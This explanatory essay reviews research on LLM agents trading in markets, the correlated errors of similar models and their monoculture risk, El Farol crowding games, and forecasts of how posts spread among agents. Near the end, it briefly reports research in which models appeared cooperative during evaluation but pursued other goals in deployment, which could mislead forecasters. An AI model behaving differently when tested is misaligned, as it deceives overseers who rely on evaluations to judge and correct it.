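Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" for behavior that involves no agreement, communication or intent. But the price leaves out the same information whatever economists call the behavior. It also matters in practice whether the behavior comes from punishment or bias, because a better learning rule can remove a bias.

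As in Kyle's model, less informative prices are not necessarily easier for the public to forecast, but the informed traders can forecast more of the later price change. In the example, they expect the price to rise a further $5 once the news is public, instead of $3.33.

Tran and Yu also put LLMs in this market. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level, although it earned about 10 percent less than competitive traders would. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano traded even less than a cartel would, but it didn't punish deviations. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, learned through reinforcement to place orders equal to the asset value it was shown. In one market this happened to earn profits as high as a cartel's, but the model placed the same orders when it traded alone.

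### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the different tasks the studies set. Ross and colleagues displayed an estimate of the value, and every model could trade towards it when nothing contradicted it. Galanis's traders had to infer the value from one another's trades, which became harder as the puzzle required more steps. Saxena and colleagues rewarded agents for predicting a price that depended on the other agents' forecasts, so knowing the correct value helped an agent little when the others were following trends.

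The rules of the market can matter as much as the traders' ability. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which computer traders made random bids. As long as the rules stopped them from trading at a loss, they captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as people did. A ban on short selling makes a market work worse, because it prevents traders who recognize a bubble from betting against it.

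Newer models often price assets more accurately, as newer versions of Llama and Gemini did in Ouyang and Sui's markets. But Gemini 3 Flash, which priced assets exactly right when trading only with copies of itself, made bubbles worse when trading with weaker agents. How a model behaves in a market of identical agents is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a mixed one.

Most of these simulations used models well behind the best available in October 2026. The headline study used GPT-4, and several of the worst bubbles occurred with models released in 2024 or early 2025. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are closer to the frontier, but later models are better still. Newer models may solve Galanis's hardest puzzle or recognize the false comments that misled Claude Sonnet 4.6. But greater ability wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to follow a bubble, or to limit orders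 when rivals also limit theirs.

The simulations also leave out outside traders who could enter the market. In a real market, a fund that noticed Llama 3.1 traders paying 25 for a share worth 14 could sell it short, if it could borrow the shares and hold the position until the price fell. The mispricing would last longer if most of the money belonged to traders whose models made the same mistake.

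## How alike AI agents are, and why it matters

Competition can correct a pricing error only if some traders don't share it. If AI agents run the same model, or different models that make the same mistakes, a market can have thousands of participants but only a few independent price estimates. Researchers call such a population a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

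### Counting agents whose errors overlap

Suppose ten agents estimate the value of a share, and each is typically off by $5. If their errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average estimate is typically off by only $1.58. If all ten make the same error, the average is still typically off by $5, so it is no more accurate than a single agent's estimate.

Most groups fall somewhere between. Let N be the number of agents, s² the variance of each agent's error, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average error is then

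s²·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

For n independent agents it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

n = N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.68, ten agents count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent agents, and their average estimate is typically off by $4.22. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.47 here. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated and all agents have equal weight, but a market gives more weight to agents with more money.

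### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on questions about popular misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. Errors from separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The correlation between different models was 0.40, and ten agents with errors this correlated would count as about 2.2 independent ones.

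Copies of Llama also traded contracts on the answers. Each agent saw the current price and bought only if its confidence in an answer was higher than that answer's price. When every agent was trying to be right, the market picked the correct answer 66 to 70 percent of the time, whether it had 5 agents or 40, compared with 70 percent for a single agent. Questions about misconceptions may exaggerate the correlation, since the models were probably trained on the same false claims.

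Models from different companies can be just as alike. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error on each event was its estimate minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

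Some of these questions were settled as early as 2019, so their outcomes might have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged the 27 percent of questions on which all three models were right and almost certain. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. This check can't detect outcomes that were in the training data of only one or two of the models.

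Forecast errors can also be highly correlated when none of the models made a mistake. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, and their errors would be identical on every toss. Part of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have foreseen. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

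Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the correct answers are known. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

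More accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the estimates from Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 percent of the questions they both get wrong, while two that are each one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74 percent. Better models may be converging on the same mistakes. But they may also be failing mainly on hard questions with one especially plausible wrong answer, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't adjust for this.

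Shared errors limit how much a group can improve its answers by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. Weaker models in the group would also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

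Other tasks give both higher and lower correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Each model's repeated answers varied independently around its usual answer, so averaging them could remove that variation. But the models' usual answers were wrong in the same direction, and their errors correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.24 between different models judging the quality of answers.

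| Study | Agents compared | Error correlation | Ten such agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Runs of one small model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Different small models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | Models from three companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 small models | 0.83, or about 0.65 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Different models as judges | 0.24 | 3.2 |

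### Which differences lead to separate failures

Whether two models come from the same company is a poor predictor of whether they make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer slightly more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard. Among the 15 small estimators, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model (from Google) and a Qwen model (from Alibaba) had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

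Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better guide. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how far each pair of models differed in meaning and in patterns of text. To compare patterns they used a compression program, which stores a text in less space by exploiting repetition. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is two responses joined together, the distance between them is

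[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two responses each compress to 100 bytes. If the joined text compresses to 150 bytes, the distance between them is 0.5. If it compresses to 190 bytes, because the responses have few patterns in common, the distance is 0.9. Tieman and Markou repeated the measurement on shuffled text to adjust these distances for how often each character appeared.

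Tieman and Markou then gave the same models ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose text patterns differed more chose the same wrong answer less often, after adjustment for chance, accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten tests. The excess of shared failures fell by about half from the pairs with the most similar text patterns to those with the least similar, but it barely changed with differences in meaning. The correlation leaves about 95 percent of the remaining variation between pairs unexplained, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of models chosen for different text patterns would perform better.

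Some of the likeness comes from how developers train models. Begin and colleagues compared small and large versions of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after its developers trained it to prefer certain answers. The correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent, so a developer who wants better answers may have to accept more similar ones.

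Retraining a model with different random settings may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of two judges that differed only in this way correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that such retraining can work when the training runs err independently. If each run has an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging a certain loan applicant, five runs will all misjudge the applicant only 0.03 percent of the time.

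Suppose instead that the error comes from a gap in the data. If one person in 1,000 belongs to some unusual but creditworthy group, a sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, however many times the developer retrains. A sample of 5,000 would reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7 percent.

### Errors that someone else can foresee

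A shared error gives an opportunity to anyone who doesn't make it, like the trader with a different method in Meng and Chen's theory.

The three models that Spiro tested all overestimated the chance that the answer to a question would be "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Someone who knew this could have improved all three sets of forecasts by lowering them. The combined forecast of Metaculus users had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. But the users could follow the news, while the models were given only the question and some background, so the gap isn't entirely due to the models' mistakes.

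If most of the money in a market follows one model, a trader who runs a copy of it on this morning's news can learn roughly what the other copies will buy, and buy first. The trader can't use the copy to find out whether those purchases are a mistake, because it would make the same mistake. If many traders run copies in advance, they will compete away the profit from buying early, but any shared error will remain in the price.

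Running a copy of a model is a much better way to learn what it would do than asking it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between models' predictions of their own behavior and what they did was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well. Training can improve models' self-predictions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one experiment in which models trained to predict their own answers did better than other models trained to predict those answers. It also cites later work that attributes this advantage to a general tendency to predict similar models better.

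### Larger joint moves

Agents that think alike also tend to act at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each place an order that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10 shares. If the orders are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 100 shares. If any two orders have a correlation of 0.68, the total's standard deviation is about 827 shares. At half a cent of price impact per share, as in the example of Kyle's model, the typical price move grows from 50 cents to about $4.13. The larger move may still be equally likely to go either way, so it is not necessarily easier to forecast.

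The minority game shows the same effect in its crowded phase, when many agents have similar strategies. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents with similar reasoning alternately overused and underused a shared resource.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which used a language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes may not account for the full 20 percent.

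### Will competitors choose to differ?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) first made the formal argument about monoculture among competing firms. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can have good reason to use the algorithm even though they would hire better people if neither did.

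For example, suppose one of three candidates is far better than the others, and each additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But if both use it, one of them hires the best candidate 87.3 percent of the time, compared with 88.4 percent if they rank independently, because an independent second ranking gives another chance to pick the best candidate if the first firm missed them.

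The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in its own model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they all used the latest models, because the models' greater accuracy outweighed their similarity. Firms in that position have little reason to look for a model that makes different mistakes.

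Firms have a reason to differ when similarity costs them money. Suppose one product has total sales of $5 and another has $2, and producers of the same product split its sales equally. Two producers would both make the $5 product, because $2.50 each is more than $2. If a third made it too, each would earn only $1.67, so one of the three would make the $2 product instead. The added competition would increase variety and raise the group's total earnings from $5 to $7. Two producers could also earn $7 between them by making different products, but whichever one switched would earn less, so they would have less variety than is best for them as a pair.

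In *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, Raghavan (2024) proved similar results for producers who use AI models and tested those results with the word game Scattergories. Each player names something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, and players who give the same valid answer split the point. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 percent of the time and Phi-3.5 68 percent. But Phi-3.5 had a wider range of valid answers, so in larger games most players would do better to use it. Raghavan calculated which model players would choose from samples of the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI agents would make the same choices.

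Agents that run the same model can also differ in their prompts, tools, private data or fine-tuning (further training for a particular use). The evidence on prompts is mixed. Raghavan tried 33 combinations of prompt and randomness setting on each of six models, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. When a program grouped the results by how they ranked possible answers, the groups matched the six models exactly. But when Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of Llama different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

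Making answers more random also lowers the correlation, but partly by adding errors. When Begin and colleagues raised the randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.21 and accuracy dropped from about 70 to 62 percent. Private data and specialized tools should help more, because they can correct a shared error instead of just adding new ones. Both Spiro and Begin's team gave every model the same questions without private data, so their results may overstate the correlation among agents that do their own research.

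*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is the most direct test of whether AI agents respond to a reward for being different. It compares language models with people in games that reward players for making either the same choice or different ones. The models adjusted to the incentive, but they were worse than people at staying different when the game rewarded it, partly because they have difficulty choosing at random. A trading firm doesn't have to rely on its agents to behave differently from its rivals' agents, since it can pick an unusual model or buy data that its rivals lack.

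Developers may supply some of the variety. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that companies competing on the same tests can reach similar overall scores while their models keep different strengths. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because one model can be better at law and another at mathematics even if they choose the same wrong answer whenever both fail. A trader looking for an error to exploit needs a model that correctly answers the questions other models get wrong.

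## Forecasting groups of AI agents outside markets

In many groups of AI agents, the members will never trade with one another. They may share a charging station or post on the same social media site, where no price moves when someone acts on a forecast and nobody earns money by correcting a shared error. The competition that makes market prices hard to predict therefore gives little reason to expect these groups to be unpredictable.

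*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as the highest accuracy that any forecast of a system could reach. A group can be predictable whether or not it is efficient. If all ten devices in a group try every hour to use a charger with room for six, they overload it every time, which is easy to forecast. If the same six use it every hour, the group is efficient and just as easy to forecast.

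### Competing for a limited resource

Several studies have tested language models on versions of the El Farol problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* reports 43 runs with three or four agents and a resource that could serve one or two of them at a time. In each round, an agent gained a point if it requested the resource when there was enough room or held back when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents knew the capacity and the recent demand but couldn't communicate.

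The study compares these AI agents with agents that choose at random, each making a request with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With four agents and room for two, that probability is one half, and more than two agents make a request, overloading the resource, in an average of 5 rounds out of 16, or 31 percent. Smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 54 percent of rounds, and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5 percent. Model size may not be the cause of this difference, because the runs also differed in the agents' instructions and in how the researchers added randomness to their choices.

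The prompts strongly affected how often the agents overcrowded. When three larger models competed for a single place, they overloaded it in 25 percent of rounds if their prompts described them as cautious, 70 percent if contrarian, 81 percent if convinced that patterns repeat, and 89 percent if optimistic. Agents choosing at random would overload it in 26 percent of rounds.

The researchers suggest that the models make requests at the same time because they reason alike. This can't be the whole explanation. Four agents that make two requests a round on average can exceed two in at most two-thirds of rounds, however correlated their requests are. The larger models had an overload rate of 72.5 percent, so they must also have made more than two requests a round on average. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated by the study's own measure, and three agents that each independently made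 a request in 80 percent of rounds would produce an overload rate of about 90 percent.

In such a group, an agent would win 64 percent of the time by holding back and only 4 percent of the time by making a request. The minority game's simple learners would have shifted towards holding back, which would have reduced the bias. The optimistic models kept making requests despite feedback every round, though their instructions pushed them to request.

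Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used seven agents built on much smaller and older models, such as GPT-2. These models don't decide anything themselves. Each reads a list of recent demand figures and assigns probabilities to the next one, and a program adds up the probabilities of all the figures that would fit within the capacity. If the total is p, the agent makes a request with probability

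d·p + (1 − d)·(1 − p),

where d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations. The simplest chose at random, as in the other study, and the others added learning, a mixture of models, or both. In the most complex population, agents also sorted themselves into groups with similar dispositions. When the resource had room for only one agent, this population overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, compared with 26 percent for random choice. When there was room for five or six, this population almost never overloaded it, whereas random choice would about 35 percent of the time. The ranking reversed when the capacity was about half the number of agents.

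Overload was low when there was plenty of room, but only three or four agents made requests on average, and the rest of the capacity went unused. The paper's title is misleading because the populations differed in diversity, learning and grouping, not in how intelligent each model was.

Neither study tested how well anyone could forecast the next round, but the overload rates show how accurate a very crude forecaster would be if it made the same prediction every time. The table gives these accuracies. Its first four rows come from *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*.

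| Group | Rounds with overload | Overload under random choice | Better fixed prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four smaller models, room for two | 53.8% | 31.3% | Overload | 53.8% |
| Four larger models, room for two | 72.5% | 31.3% | Overload | 72.5% |
| Three cautious models, room for one | 25% | 25.9% | No overload | 75% |
| Three optimistic models, room for one | 89% | 25.9% | Overload | 89% |
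| Johnson's most complex population, room for one | 91.5% | 26.4% | Overload | 91.5% |

If four agents each tossed a coin, a forecaster who always predicted "no overload" would be right 69 percent of the time. By this measure, the four smaller models were harder to forecast than coin-tossing agents, and the larger ones were slightly easier, though both groups were less efficient than the coin-tossing agents. A forecaster who also used the history of each run might do better.

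Johnson's agents were also predictable in how they grouped. In a typical run with room for two, they split within about 50 rounds into two opposing groups of three, plus one loner, and stayed fairly stable in that division for the remaining 450 rounds. But Johnson had programmed the rules for joining and leaving groups, so this is little evidence that AI agents would form such groups by themselves.

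In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle and gave them no goal. The agents could move around and send messages to others nearby. Only those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or crowded, and it became crowded when 12 agents were there. In all ten runs, attendance rose to 12 and then settled slightly above it.

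Takata and colleagues didn't compare this with random choice. If 20 people each had a 60 percent chance of going to the bar, it would be crowded about 60 percent of the time. The GPT-4o agents seem to have done worse, since attendance tended to stay above the threshold. The total was easy to forecast after a few runs, but it was harder to predict which agents would be inside, because they started identical except for their positions. Some never entered, and in one run an agent left to make room for others.

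A small change in the prompt altered the group's behavior. In the bar runs, agents gathered in groups before going in, but when Takata and colleagues replaced "bar" with "library", the agents mostly went in alone. In another run with different starting positions, groups entered together, discussed the crowding and then left together. Someone who had seen only the ten original runs would have had no reason to expect either result.

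### The same model with different information or instructions

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games for 20 rounds each, and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could observe. In an El Farol game, the group's payoff tended to fall as the agents saw more. In games where agents gained by making the same choice, more information helped or made little difference. Agents tended to imitate the agents they observed in five of the games and to avoid their choices in the El Farol game, so a forecaster needs to know which agents each agent can observe.

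Ilami and Heydari had adjusted the El Farol game beforehand because the agents otherwise tended to stay home together. They set the capacity at 70 percent and presented going to the bar as the desirable choice, and attendance then swung back and forth. Someone who knew which version of the prompt the agents had received could easily forecast either pattern.

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), Gemini agents bid for shares of a resource. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at $2, receive a share in proportion to their bids, and pay what they bid. If both bid 50 cents, each gets half the resource and gains 50 cents, and neither can do better by changing only its own bid. If both bid 10 cents, each still gets half but gains 90 cents.

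Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round ended up at the competitive bids. Agents told that there would be ten rounds and that lower bids would help everyone moved close to the best joint outcome. Yao and colleagues conclude that language models tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity. But the agents in the ten-round version were also advised to bid low, match low bids and punish high ones, so they may have just followed instructions. When agents weren't told how many rounds there would be, their behavior became unstable and depended heavily on the model.

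Yao and colleagues also fitted formulas to the agents' choices. In one, the weight an agent gives to others' profits is proportional to the number of rounds left, so cooperation should fade towards the end. They derived the formulas from the same kind of runs they describe, so a good fit doesn't show that the formulas could forecast new runs.

### When agents copy one another

In a resource game, each request makes further requests less worthwhile, whereas people may be more willing to share a post that their contacts have shared. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured agents one at a time and used the results to forecast how far political posts would spread among 1,000 agents.

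The agents all ran Mistral 7B, a small open model. Each prompt described a user trying to maximize engagement, showed the post, and gave how many accounts the user followed and how many of those supported the post. The agent answered yes or no when asked whether to share the post. Baumann and Starnini made their forecast in three steps and then tested it.

1. They measured one agent's response. For an agent with k contacts, m of whom have shared the post, they put the same question to the model 200 times. The fraction of yes answers is f(m,k).
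2. They allowed for repeated chances, because an agent that declines decides again whenever another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is F(m,k) = 1 − [1 − f(1,k)]·[1 − f(2,k)]·…·[1 − f(m,k)]. If the chances at one, two and three contacts are 10, 30 and 60 percent, F is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 75 percent.
3. They put F into a mean-field calculation, which replaces the details of the network with q, the average chance that a contact has shared. A contact's decision depends on its own contacts, each of whom has also shared with chance q, so the calculation looks for a value of q that is consistent with itself.
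4. They compared the results with full simulations in which the language model made every decision.

A simplified case shows how the third step produces a tipping point. Suppose every agent has four contacts and shares a post once two of them have, and a fraction s of the agents share it at the start. Leaving aside the link through which we reach a contact, that contact has three others. The chance that at least two of them have shared is 3q² − 2q³, so

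q = s + (1 − s)·(3q² − 2q³).

If 10 percent of agents share the post at the start, repeating the calculation raises q from 10 percent to 12.5, then 13.9, and eventually 16.7, where it stops. About 22 percent of the agents end up sharing the post. If 12 percent share it at the start, which is above the tipping point of one agent in nine (about 11 percent), q rises to 100 percent and every agent shares it.

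The forecasts closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points, in three kinds of network. In a random network where agents had five contacts on average, posts needed about 6 to 21 percent of agents to share them initially in order to reach half the population. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than forecast.

Baumann and Starnini say this agreement should be expected. The agents have no memory, and their prompts contain only the post and the two numbers, so in the full simulation the researchers mostly repeat questions they have already asked. Testing what happens when a forecaster leaves something out is more informative.

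### Why the number of contacts matters

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. In both cases 20 percent of contacts had shared the post, so a forecaster who recorded only the percentage would treat them as the same.

To measure the resulting error, Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses across all the numbers of contacts in a network. In one network, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few had more than a hundred. Agents with ten or more contacts were only 11 percent of the population but had 94 percent of the weight in the average. These agents shared after a smaller percentage of their contacts had, so using the average produced forecasts of huge cascades from almost no initial sharers. In the full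 simulations, huge cascades occurred only when about 6 to 15 percent of agents shared initially.

Averaging could also make the forecast too low. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun," shared it 82 percent of the time, but the averaged response was 45 percent. In a sparse network, the averaged forecast therefore missed a cascade that began with 1.6 percent of the agents and reached about 73 percent. No single correction would fix both kinds of error. Averaging causes no error if every agent has the same number of contacts.

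Errors in the measured response matter most near the tipping point. In the four-contact example with 10 percent initial sharers, each additional sharer leads to 0.75 more on average, so the effect of a small error is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The factor is about 1.5 with 5 percent initial sharers, and it grows without limit as the population approaches the tipping point.

### Running the agents in advance

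A forecaster who has the model and prompts behind a group of AI agents can restart the group to see whether it does the same thing again, and can ask each agent the same question 200 times. Nobody could have restarted the stock market in March 2000 to see whether Palm would be overpriced again, or questioned each buyer that many times. Baumann and Starnini point out that a language model given the same prompt behaves the same way in a measurement as in a group, whereas people in a laboratory may behave differently from people elsewhere.

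The market argument assumes that an outside forecaster knows no more than the competitors do, but a developer who can run every agent in advance may know far more than any of them. The agents in the cascade experiments also had nothing to gain from making the forecast wrong.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so rerunning copies of a group of agents shows how often each outcome occurs, but not which one will occur next time. Near a tipping point, a message may spread to most of the network in one run and die out in another that starts with the same number of sharers.

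The forecaster also needs to know what each agent will see. The same larger models overloaded a resource in 25 or 89 percent of rounds depending on a sentence or two in their prompts, which outsiders may not be able to read. Measuring the agents' responses also takes many queries. Baumann and Starnini made about two million for each post, because they covered agents with up to 155 contacts and the number of queries grows with the square of the number of contacts. Measuring ten personalities separately would have taken about 20 million. If agents remember earlier decisions, the formula in the second step no longer holds.

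Trivedi and colleagues argue that this growth in possibilities soon makes it impractical to model every agent involved. Forecasters usually simplify the problem by treating the other agents as fixed, which fails when those agents adapt. Agents may also change their behavior because they expect someone to predict it. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which models appeared cooperative during evaluation but pursued other goals in deployment. Probing such a model could mislead forecasters about what it would do later. The cascade results can't rule out this problem, because the Mistral agents knew nothing about any forecast.

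This argument is weaker when the forecast is private and the agents can't tell a test from normal use. But Trivedi and colleagues also point out that deploying a capable system among people and other agents creates unprecedented situations, and a simulation can include only those its designers think of. They accept that such adaptation is "predictable in kind" even when its details are uncertain, and they recommend testing a system among agents that respond to it.

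Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that agents adapting to one another can produce feedback loops, and that a minor change in how agents are connected can transform a group's behavior. They call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The El Farol and cascade experiments compared simulated agents only with other simulations or with theory.

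### From small games to large populations

The specific overload rates and tipping points probably won't carry over to other groups. Most of the experiments used one model, and all of the models are well behind the best available in October 2026. Newer models may recognize an El Farol problem and hold back more often, but they could also respond more strongly to each other's choices.

A study of four agents could also miss the main source of uncertainty in a large population, because the correlated choices of similar agents widen the swings in total demand far more in a large group. With four agents, a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents' choices raises the variance of the total by 30 percent, which would be hard to notice in a short experiment. With 1,000 agents, the same correlation makes the variance about 100 times as large. If each of the 1,000 agents makes a request 60 percent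 of the time, the total will usually be within about 30 of 600 when they choose independently, but the range is about ten times as wide with this correlation.

The method should generalize better than the numbers. Baumann and Starnini suggest starting with a simple measured response and adding personality, memory and other details until the forecasts match full simulations. A mismatch shows that the forecaster has left something out, but a match is less informative because the simulation may leave out the same thing. For example, if deployed agents can message one another and the simulated ones can't, the forecast and the simulation could agree perfectly and both be wrong.
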